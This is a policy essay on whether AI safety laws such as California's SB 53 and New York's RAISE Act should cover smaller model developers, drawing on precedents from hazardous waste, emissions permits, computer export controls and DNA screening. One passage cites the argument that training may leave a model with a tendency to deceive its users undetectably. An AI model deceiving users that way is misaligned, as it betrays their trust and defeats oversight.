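The usual argument for letting an agency change a law's coverage is that AI develops faster than legislatures act. A California bill introduced in January typically becomes law in the autumn and takes effect the next January, and several generations of models may appear in that time.

The record so far only partly supports this argument, because legislators in the European Union and New York changed their laws faster than the Commission decided whether to use a power meant to allow quick changes. While the Commission was considering its threshold, it proposed broader changes to the AI Act in November 2025. Parliament and the Council adopted them as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on July 8, less than eight months later. New York rewrote the RAISE Act within about nine months of passing it.

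Those cases may be unusually favourable. Companies facing deadlines wanted changes, which gave legislators a reason to hurry. A proposal to regulate startups that have no duties now would have no such deadline, and the startups would probably oppose it. Legislatures are also badly suited to judging individual models. No parliament will pass a law about V4.1-Flash before its successor comes out, so an agency's speed matters most for designating models.

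Agencies can also learn more about the technology than legislatures can. The EU's panel has 60 specialists, whereas the California committee that considered SB 53's final changes heard only a few minutes of testimony. Expertise helps most with questions of fact, such as whether one model matches another's hacking ability, and less with deciding how much cost a company with $20 million in revenue should bear to reduce a small chance of disaster.

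Voters can hold legislators responsible for that second decision more easily than they can an agency. California's July 2025 bill reflected this distinction by leaving the question of small developers to legislators. The EU takes a middle course for its threshold, because elected members of Parliament can veto a delegated act without having to write one. South Korea's National Assembly cannot veto the decree in this way and would have to amend the act itself.

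Developers care most about knowing the rules before they spend money. A large training run takes months, and a company may have raised the money a year earlier. If an agency cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 halfway through, companies with runs between those levels would have new duties. Designation is even harder to predict, because developers can't calculate beforehand how their models will do on an official's tests. The EU softens the effect by letting a provider ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. Bertuzzi described the threshold question as a test of whether the EU could adapt its rules while keeping them predictable, and the difficulty of doing both may partly explain the Commission's slowness.

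American legislatures can delegate the decision if they do so explicitly. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the Supreme Court of California held that a legislative body must decide fundamental policy itself but may let others apply it if it provides adequate safeguards. For federal laws, the United States Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but it accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term. An agency with a clear instruction to adjust a threshold would therefore have a much stronger legal basis for doing so than New York's office, which has only a general power to make rules.

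Giving an agency the power to adjust a threshold will not necessarily widen coverage. Companies above the threshold know that they are paying for compliance and can ask their governments for relief, as European firms appear to have done through France and Germany. The people a dangerous small model might harm do not know in advance that they would be the victims, and they have no particular reason to lobby for a lower threshold. An agency that only responds to those who contact it will therefore tend to raise its threshold over time.

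The Commission can partly counteract this because it may designate a model for its capabilities, even if the model is small and old. The scientific panel's members have been appointed partly to notice such cases. But the threshold provision itself does not require anyone to check whether models below 10^25 have become more dangerous. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26, Europe's coverage of cheaper models will depend almost entirely on how often the Commission designates them.

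## What happened when other fields changed who their rules covered?

In finding (n), California's legislature wrote that lawmakers may need to regulate smaller developers later, but it set no date. American regulators in other fields have also started with the largest sources of a danger and left the rest for later. In 1984 Congress ordered that hazardous waste rules be extended to smaller businesses, and the extension took effect. The Supreme Court ended a plan to phase in greenhouse gas permits. As fast computers became common, officials stopped controlling most of them. A plan to tighten DNA screening stalled for more than a year before the government partly revived it. Four cases are too few to show how often postponed coverage takes effect, but they suggest what determines whether it does.

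### Hazardous waste: extended by statute

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its main rules for identifying hazardous waste in May 1980, under a 1976 law. It estimated that 760,000 businesses and institutions produced such waste, most of them in tiny amounts. The table is based on numbers in EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1980).

| Waste produced per month | Number of producers | Share of all hazardous waste |
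|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 563,000 | 0.23% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 132,000 | About 0.8% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 kg | About 27,000 | About 1.3% |
| Over 5,000 kg | About 40,000 | 97.7% |

In 1978 EPA proposed exempting only producers of less than 100 kg of waste a month. The final rules exempted most producers of less than 1,000 kg, provided that their waste went to an approved site. EPA raised the limit mainly because it and the states lacked staff. A 100 kg limit would have left them 200 to 300 staff-years short in the first full year, compared with under 100 for a 1,000 kg limit.

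EPA acknowledged that a 100 kg limit would protect people better. It had found 11 incidents in which less than 1,000 kg of waste caused damage or injury at a managed disposal site. Nine involved a single container, such as a 55-gallon drum of flammable or corrosive material. A full drum usually weighs more than 100 kg, so the lower limit would have covered most of these cases. Very few incidents involved smaller amounts. EPA therefore promised to start work within two to five years on a rule covering producers of more than 100 kg.

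Many companies had asked EPA to set limits according to how dangerous each waste was. EPA liked the idea but couldn't rank hundreds of wastes without very subjective judgments, so it based most limits on weight alone. For certain extremely toxic chemicals, it set limits as low as 1 kg. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI similarly combined a general computing threshold with a much lower one for biological models.

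Four and a half years later, the 1,000 kg exemption was still in place. Congress then passed a law, signed on November 8, 1984, that required EPA to issue standards for producers of 100 to 1,000 kg by March 31, 1986. According to EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1985), if the agency had missed that date, rules written into the statute would have applied automatically, requiring small producers to use sites with a hazardous waste permit or interim approval, keep shipping records for three years and report missing shipments twice a year. Environmental Law Reporter (1984) calls this provision a "hammer".

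The statute's fallback rules gave small businesses such as dry cleaners, even those that disliked regulation, a reason to want EPA to finish its own rules on time. Congress had allowed the agency to write lighter standards for them. EPA's 1985 proposal dropped the three-year records and the twice-yearly reports, let small producers store waste for 180 days instead of 90, and excused them from writing a formal emergency plan.

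EPA issued its final rule in March 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that it affected about 100,000 businesses, including service stations, printers and laundries. Zimmerman's *RCRA amendments* cites an earlier EPA estimate that regulation would cover 175,000 businesses and another half a percent of the country's waste.

This case is the closest to what finding (n) suggests, but waste differs from AI in two important ways. A drum of solvent was as dangerous in 1986 as in 1980, so EPA's limits kept marking the same level of danger, whereas a developer can get more ability from the same amount of computing each year. The damage from waste also depends roughly on its quantity. By exempting 1% of the waste, EPA probably left out a small part of the harm, though more than 1% if small producers were careless. A catastrophe of the kind SB 53 addresses could come from a single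 model, so a law that covered 99% of the computing could still miss the model that caused it.

### Greenhouse gas permits: stopped in court

The Clean Air Act requires some industrial plants to get permits if they emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the kind of plant. Those are large amounts of soot or sulphur dioxide, but the heating system in a big apartment building can emit that much carbon dioxide. When EPA began regulating greenhouse gases from cars, it concluded that the permit rules would apply to these gases too, from January 2, 2011. It estimated that this would have increased the number of sources needing one kind of permit from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million.

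EPA tried to avoid this by replacing the statutory amounts with much higher ones, in EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010). It planned to cover more sources in steps:

1. From January 2011, plants that already needed a permit because of another pollutant also had to control their greenhouse gases, if a project would add at least 75,000 tons a year.
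2. From July 2011, new plants emitting at least 100,000 tons a year needed a permit because of greenhouse gases alone.
3. By July 1, 2012, EPA would decide whether to go lower. It ruled out anything below 50,000 tons in this step, and an EPA fact sheet promised not to require permits from smaller sources before April 30, 2016.

EPA made the third decision roughly on time. In its *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2012), published that July, EPA chose not to lower the thresholds, explaining that state permit offices had not had enough time to build up staff and expertise.

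EPA had defended the whole plan by arguing that applying the statutory amounts at once would have absurd results, that the agencies could not administer so many permits, and that a regulator may deal with a problem one step at a time. EPA (2012) restates these three legal arguments.

The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* in June 2014. The statute clearly set thresholds of 100 and 250 tons, and the Court held that an agency could not change those numbers because they were inconvenient. EPA had justified phasing in the rules by arguing that requiring millions of permits would be absurd. The Court agreed that it would be, but concluded from this that Congress had never meant greenhouse gases alone to trigger the permit requirement.

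The Court let EPA keep the first step, which covered plants that needed permits anyway. Those plants produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and the plants added in later steps produced about 3%. EPA therefore lost little immediate coverage, but it could no longer use these permits to reach small sources.

EPA's statute set a low threshold that the agency wanted to raise, while California's SB 53 sets a high threshold that lawmakers might want to lower. Both thresholds are set by statute, so officials can't promise later coverage unless legislators have given them the power to change the thresholds.

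Emissions are also a poor model for AI risk. Each ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm wherever it comes from, so EPA could estimate what it gave up by exempting small sources. Nobody can say what share of the danger from AI comes from models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### High-performance computers: controlled less as they spread

The United States has long required licences to export powerful computers to certain countries, partly because those countries could use them to design weapons. In the 1990s it measured their performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer above a certain threshold needed a licence if the buyer was in a country such as China or Russia.

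| When the president announced it | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| In force in 1993 | 195 |
| In force in late 1995 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 (in force from January 1996) | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 until August 2000, military buyers had a lower threshold than civilian buyers, and the table gives the military one. The civilian threshold was 7,000 in 1996. The general threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months.

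Officials argued that export controls could not work for computers that anyone could buy. *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study of the policy, had concluded that exports of some computer systems could not be effectively controlled. By 2000 the Clinton administration had committed to reviewing the threshold every six months to avoid restricting mass-market machines.

Congress briefly reversed some of the changes after reports that American computers had reached Russian and Chinese military research sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. A 1997 law also required the president to justify each increase by reporting on whether foreign companies sold similar computers, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect national security.

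These questions resemble the earlier distinction between relative and absolute danger. Foreign sales help show how much an American export adds to what buyers can already get, while military uses concern what someone could do with the machine, even if other countries also sell it.

*Export Controls* (2002), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the increase in the export control threshold for computers to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). GAO found that officials had concentrated on foreign sales and had assessed even those poorly. An industry group had asked for the increase, and companies had told officials that powerful new servers would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. By May, only one of the ten companies named in the president's report was making such a server. The president's report also contained little analysis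 of military uses and did not discuss what China or Russia, which already had experience with such computers, might do with them.

GAO also criticised MTOPS as an outdated measure of performance. Officials disagreed about whether these computers could still be controlled. The State Department argued that a country could link many weaker computers into a cluster, while a Defense Department analysis had concluded that clusters did not match a single powerful machine.

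The government also lost information when it raised the threshold. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. Officials relied more on exporters to record who was using the machines, but the exporters' reports were incomplete.

Other countries later accepted the American number. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate export controls, revised its lists in December 2002, which raised the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, replaced MTOPS with a different measure in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau raised the threshold again in 2011 and 2016.

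American officials have already applied the same logic to AI models. In January 2025, a Commerce Department rule restricted exports of the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule exempted every open-weight model and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight ones. It would therefore have stopped covering a closed model once an open-weight model surpassed it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists the rule as defunct.

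This approach makes more sense for exports than for safety duties. An export licence is meant to stop a rival from getting something, so it achieves little if the rival can buy the same thing elsewhere. SB 53 mainly makes developers plan for dangers and disclose what they are doing. If ten companies can train a model that helps with cyberattacks, there may be more reason to ask each of them for a safety plan than if only one could.

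### DNA screening: delayed by a change of policy

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus or toxin gene. The United States issued voluntary guidance on this screening in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how the government revised the guidance in 2023 and then, under Biden's executive order on AI, made screening a condition of research funding.

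The resulting framework came out on April 29, 2024. Scientists with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers would at first check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and from October 2026 they would check sequences as short as 50. A customer could try to avoid the checks by ordering shorter pieces and joining them. For a gene of 1,500 letters, that would take at least 8 pieces under the 200-letter minimum and at least 31 under the 50-letter minimum. Laboratories also buy many short pieces for harmless work, so the lower minimum means checking far more orders.

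The October 2026 step would also have changed screening by requiring suppliers to catch sequences that were dangerous because of what they did, even if they did not resemble anything on a government list (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

President Trump signed an order on biological research on May 5, 2025, that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed that deadline by fifteen months. In September 2026, the federal health department's preparedness office page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still listed a new version as forthcoming. Suppliers could not be sure which rules applied in the meantime. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* told customers to expect stricter checks on short sequences from October. Ram, writing eleven days before the change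 was due, treated that date as valid but noted that the promised guidance had not appeared. But ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* described the old framework as already scrapped.

The government issued a new policy on November 5, 2026, about three weeks after the original date for the stricter checks. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from officially approved suppliers, which will verify customers and screen sequences of 50 base pairs or more, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last stage should begin in October 2027, a year later than the 2024 framework planned.

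The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but pointed out that a terrorist could still order shorter pieces of DNA from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall, another biosecurity researcher, noted that it doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. The policy also leaves out buyers without federal funding, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should cover them. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would do so by requiring all gene synthesis providers to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

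The history of DNA screening shows that a planned extension can be delayed even when few people oppose it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes support from both parties and from industry. A proposal to regulate AI startups would probably have much less support.

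Screening has an advantage that AI laws lack, because customers must go back to a DNA supplier for every new sequence and the supplier can refuse each time. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users no longer need the developer's permission. Benchtop machines weaken screening's advantage because their owners can make DNA without placing an order, and in that respect they resemble open-weight models.

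### Why did only one extension fully take effect?

| | Hazardous waste | Greenhouse gas permits | Computer exports | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | In a statute, with fallback rules | In EPA's own rule, and only for a decision | None for wider coverage | In a framework the president could replace |
| Evidence about small sources | Recorded injuries and damage | Estimated share of emissions | Reports of military use, little analysis | Mostly expert judgement about evasion |
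| Newly covered parties | 100,000 to 175,000 businesses | Potentially millions of sources | None, since coverage shrank | DNA suppliers and their federally funded customers |
| Could control still work? | Yes, at disposal sites | Yes, but with too many permits | Officials disagreed | Partly |
| Result | Rules extended in 1986 | Struck down in 2014 | Threshold raised nearly a thousandfold by 2002 | New policy in 2026, for funded buyers only |

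The deadline for waste worked better than the others because Congress decided what would happen if EPA did nothing. EPA also acted on its 2012 deadline for greenhouse gases, but it had promised only to consider smaller sources, and it decided not to cover them. The yearly reviews in California, New York and Illinois are closer to that promise, because officials can meet every deadline in those laws without recommending that anyone new be covered.

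Evidence of harm probably helped too. EPA had records of injuries and leaking drums before Congress acted, and it surveyed small producers by mail in 1983 and 1984, so it knew what they did with their waste when it wrote the new standards. No comparable record exists for models behind the frontier, and SB 53 doesn't require their developers to supply one. But a strong record may not be enough, since EPA recognised the case for a 100 kg limit in 1980 and still delayed it.

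The number of newly covered parties is less of an obstacle for AI regulators than it was for EPA. According to Epoch AI's list, cutting California's threshold to 10^25 operations in mid-2025 would have added about 31 models from even fewer companies, and a state office could read a safety framework for each model. The burden would grow as more developers crossed the lower threshold, and it would be far greater if a law covered everyone who retrains a published model.

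Whether control is still possible depends on what a law requires. By the time the government raised the computer threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, a buyer who was refused a licence might have linked weaker machines instead. A state would have even less success withdrawing a published model, but it could still require a startup to test its next model before release, no matter how many similar models people had already downloaded.

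## What are the objections to regulating smaller developers?

Many critics think a state should not make startups test their models, even if it can. They say that extending frontier laws would burden small companies, discourage open-weight models and restrain only the developers who choose to obey. Some would rather regulate large companies or harmful uses, and others want to wait for better evidence. These objections are much stronger against detailed duties for people who cheaply retrain existing models than against modest reporting duties for companies that spend millions of dollars on training.

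### Would compliance costs protect the largest companies?

Writing a safety framework takes roughly the same work whether a company earns $20 million or $20 billion, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. A rule that is harder for newcomers to afford can shield established companies from competition. High computing thresholds are attractive for this reason because, as *Regulating the AI Frontier* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, they automatically exempt smaller developers.

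Large developers have also already done much of the work these laws require. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints Anthropic's letter of support, which said the bill would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed. OpenAI or Google could keep publishing what they do now at little expense, while a startup would have to begin from nothing. Anthropic stood to benefit from the bill, which would stop large rivals from dropping their safety programmes to save money. But it also praised the exemption for small companies, which a company trying to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to do.

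Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 or the EU's code of practice costs developers. The estimates for similar rules are rough:

- Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, opposed New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate the work involved. They gave 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that.
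- The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule for large training runs would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, according to Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). Three trade groups said this was much too low.
- *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. These are for the act in general and not for the code.

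Rinehart also gave the Commerce Department's rule to three chatbots, which estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. He thought this suggested that official estimates were too optimistic, but two of the three were close to the official number, and no one has compared any of them with a real company's records. His RAISE estimate is also out of date because New York has since rewritten the law. The version the chatbots read required outside audits. The final law does not, but it makes large developers register and file quarterly risk assessments, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

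Even poor estimates can show where the burden would become serious. Suppose a company needs 2,810 hours, the highest of the RAISE estimates, and pays $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in an official assessment of California's privacy rules. Compliance would cost about $283,000. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as in the earlier examples, this amount compares with the cost of training as follows.

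| Operations used in training | Cost of training | Paperwork as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $100 million | 0.3% |
| 10^25 | $10 million | 3% |
| 10^24 | $1 million | 28% |
| 10^23 | $100,000 | 283% |

The cost of paperwork is a poor reason to exempt Northgate, the invented company whose best model took 4 × 10^25 operations, but a good reason not to demand the same paperwork from someone who spends $100,000 retraining a published model. Marsh Street, with $20 million in revenue, falls in between. Its paperwork would cost 1.4% of its revenue, which would be noticeable but probably affordable.

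These sums leave out the cost of testing. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they assess catastrophic risks but does not prescribe any tests, so a company could comply cheaply by testing very little. A startup that tested thoroughly might spend far more than $283,000. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* points out that the duties in California, New York and Illinois overlap but are not the same, so the startup could also have to do some of the work three times.

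Supporters of these laws have two replies. The first is that governments can reduce the fixed costs. The European Commission provides a ready-made form for documenting models, and companies that sign the EU's code need less paperwork to show compliance than companies that don't, according to CSET. The second is that such duties must be feasible because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the code voluntarily, as the RAISE Act's sponsors argued in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025). The signatures are decent evidence about large companies but little evidence about small ones, because the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models, and most of the smaller signatories probably took on no safety duties by signing.

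Companies oppose these laws for reasons beyond concern for startups. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supports the RAISE Act, reported that the political committee Leading the Future had chosen Assemblymember Alex Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. AI executives had given the committee more than $100 million. Yet Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, placed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million on computing, so startups had little to fear from it.

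Large companies might also shape the rules that small ones have to follow. The federal executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI that every frontier developer would have to obey. Lawfare reports that critics expect the industry to capture such a body, but argues that careful design could prevent this. If the body's authority later extended to smaller developers, established companies could write standards that their new competitors could not afford to meet.

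### Open-weight developers can't take a model back

Developers can meet many safety duties only if they can see how people use their models and can cut off access. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do neither, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that malicious users can easily ignore the licence. A law that required every developer to monitor its users or withdraw a dangerous model would therefore effectively ban publishing weights.

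Such a ban would take away some benefits of open-weight models. Researchers who simulate human behaviour sometimes need a model that will produce toxic language, which most closed models suppress. Closed developers also retire old models, so other scientists cannot repeat experiments that used them. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Competition may also make the whole system safer, because a flaw in one widely used model can affect every product built on it. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a vast number of computers because they relied on the same few processor designs.

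Several of the paper's contributors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla AI, Meta and the Open Source Initiative, though they were not speaking for their employers. They acknowledge that the benefits have limits, since some research needs training data as well as weights, and developers of open-weight models often don't release the data. Open developers also tend to see less of the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their models.

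The best reply is that a developer that cannot recall a model has more reason to test it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. A duty to run similar tests would not require control over the model after release. Other duties can also fit open-weight models. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, so a developer that never learns of an incident has not broken the rule. Members of the public can also report incidents directly to the state. Companies that host open-weight models know which ones their customers are running, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers might arrange some monitoring with them.

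This answers much of the objection, but the cost problem is worse here. OpenAI's study simulated an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. A startup that gives its model away may have no revenue to pay for a test like that, and a cheaper test might miss what a determined attacker could achieve. Lawmakers could reasonably require some testing before release, but requiring tests to OpenAI's standard would stop many small developers from publishing their models.

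### Would only the careful developers comply?

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how the enormous amounts of scarce computing and energy needed to train the largest models have kept the industry centralised and fairly easy for regulators to follow. As smaller training runs produce the same abilities, regulators would have to deal with many more developers, some of them abroad and some anonymous. Reckless startups would ignore the law or stay just outside it, leaving responsible ones to write safety plans. A company could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, for example, to avoid a threshold of 10^25.

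New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That is $1.3 million per developer if the act covers eight large developers, the upper end of Brookings' estimate for California. Covering a hundred would leave about $100,000 for each, some of which would go on computer systems. The new office announced its first full-time employee only in September 2026. It may take action against a large developer that fails to register, but a spokesperson would not tell The Paypers how.

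Foreign developers would be even harder to regulate. The RAISE Act can cover a company wherever it is headquartered, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but New York would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese startup with no American office. The state might instead put pressure on American companies that host the startup's model. However, firms that only host, use or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Covering them would take another law, and anyone could still download the model from a foreign site.

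How much this matters depends on what a law is for. Suppose 20 developers have models that can help with a cyberattack, and 18 of them obey a law requiring strong safeguards. An attacker can use one of the other two models, so the law prevents few deliberate attacks. If the law instead requires developers to report incidents and the same 18 comply, the government will learn a good deal about how the ability is spreading. The information would be biased, because the developers that don't report are probably the least careful, but the government would still know more than California knows now about models below the threshold. Safeguards at the 18 companies could also prevent accidents and thefts, because a company's own precautions reduce those risks whatever its competitors do.

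### Should lawmakers regulate large companies instead of models?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier laws should apply to companies based on what they spend rather than how they trained a particular model. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. Ball joined the White House's science office after writing the paper.

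They point out that some dangers come from how a company operates. A spy might steal the method for training a powerful model, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models under control. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a capable one knows nothing about biological weapons but a weaker one does. American regulators already supervise banks as whole institutions, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. They approve drugs one at a time, because what a manufacturer does later does not usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous.

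Ball and Ramakrishnan would exempt small companies because governments employ few people who understand frontier AI. Those people would have less time for the most dangerous systems if they also had to supervise startups. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that rules covering ever more companies could hold back innovation across the economy.

A law triggered by spending would deal with one part of the problem in finding (n), because it could cover all of a large company's models, including the cheap ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in SB 1047. Under their trigger, OpenAI could not avoid its duties by making a model smaller.

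A $1 billion spending trigger would not cover a small company with a dangerous model. The company in the earlier example, which waited 20 months and then reached an ability for $50 million, would still be far below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators would rarely have to update a spending trigger because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. That is an advantage for a law about the frontier, but it does not help with companies that catch up cheaply. Legislators could lower the trigger to $50 million, but the law would then cover startups again.

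### Should lawmakers regulate harmful uses?

Newsom's veto message suggested judging AI systems partly by how people use them. Rinehart goes further and argues that the real danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons comes from access to the materials needed to make them. He also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warn that people can easily misuse even a model that developers have somehow made safe. On this view, governments should guard dangerous materials and punish crimes, whichever model the criminal used. Many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

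Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. Training may give a model a tendency to deceive people, possibly including its users, who usually could not detect or fix this.

Rules on use can also cost more than rules on developers, because far more organisations use AI than train it. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required many businesses to write impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They concede that judges might have rejected this reading as absurd.

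Public bodies in California had similar worries about AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. The University of California's health system estimated the bill would cost $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that, according to figures AEI reproduces. The State Water Board feared the bill might even cover Excel workbooks. Organisations that would have to follow a law have a reason to overestimate its cost, and a large hospital system uses many automated tools. Still, $42 million is about 150 times the $283,000 calculated above for a developer's paperwork.

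The case for controlling materials is strongest in biology. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which model the customer used, so screening works even if no law covers that model. Cyberattacks have no equivalent supplier, because an attacker may need only a computer and a copy of the weights. Criminal penalties may deter some attackers, but governments often cannot identify or arrest those who work from abroad. Relying on rules about use would therefore leave a larger gap in cybersecurity than in biology.

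### Is it too early to act?

Those who want to wait can point out that there is little evidence that models behind the frontier are dangerous. None is known to have caused a catastrophe, and in the trial with novices, AI models from mid-2025 gave no significant help with laboratory work. A legislature that acts on a prediction may require the wrong tests or choose the wrong threshold. Companies would then build their procedures around its mistake, and officials might be slow to correct it.

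This is one side of the "evidence dilemma" that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe. On the other side, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by nearly 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities improve suddenly.

Whether an extension is worth its cost depends largely on the size of the disaster it might prevent. As a rough calculation, if it covered 100 companies and each spent $283,000 a year, it would cost about $28 million a year. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage. To justify its cost, the extension would need to lower the yearly chance of a disaster that size by 2.8 percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect from paperwork. For a $100 billion disaster, such as a serious epidemic, the required reduction is only 0.028 points. The calculation ignores deaths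 and the useful products that companies might delay or abandon. No one can measure a change as small as 0.028 points, so people who worry about very large disasters will tend to favour acting early, and others will see no proof that the law has any effect.

Legislators can repeal a bad rule, as New York did with its clause on distilled models before the clause took effect, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. This favours acting early, particularly on open-weight models, although a later repeal does not help a startup that has already closed.

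A law that applied to whichever models had dangerous abilities might remove some of the uncertainty. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on abilities and update it over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a serious drawback in this approach, because a developer that is covered only if its model proves dangerous has a reason not to test for danger. They also think such a definition is hard to write while the dangerous properties remain "murky and contested". A government could avoid the first problem by testing models itself, but it would need the staff to do so.

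Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier regulation should, for now, mainly help the public and policymakers understand the risks. They apply this only to large developers, but the same reasoning supports asking smaller ones for some information. Asking for a short report on a model's abilities would commit legislators to very little and help them judge whether finding (n) was coming true.

### Critics who say the gap already exists

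Several opponents of SB 53 complained that it did too little about small developers. In a September 2025 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, warned of "small but malicious models" and said that the bill imposed significant costs on developers of capable but responsible ones. The Chamber of Progress has warned that thresholds based on computing costs could overlook risky smaller models, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. These groups represent large technology companies, among others, and those companies would gain from a test that exempted some of their models or put similar burdens on their smaller rivals.

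The three groups correctly identified a gap, but their example doesn't support the remedy they emphasised. They objected to judging developers by revenue and cited DeepSeek, whose main models probably fall below SB 53's computing threshold anyway. Covering those models would require a lower computing threshold or a test of what models can do.

Anthropic defends the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. This is true of any one company, but there are many more small companies than large ones. If each of 300 small developers has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model in a given year, about three will do so. The exemption is therefore easier to defend while only a few small companies are near the frontier.

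The trade groups also asked California to clarify that a frontier developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. This seems fair to the original developer, which may know nothing about the changes. But if the company that modified the model used too little computing power to be covered by the law, no one would have a duty to assess the modified model.

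## What could trigger an extension, and what form could it take?

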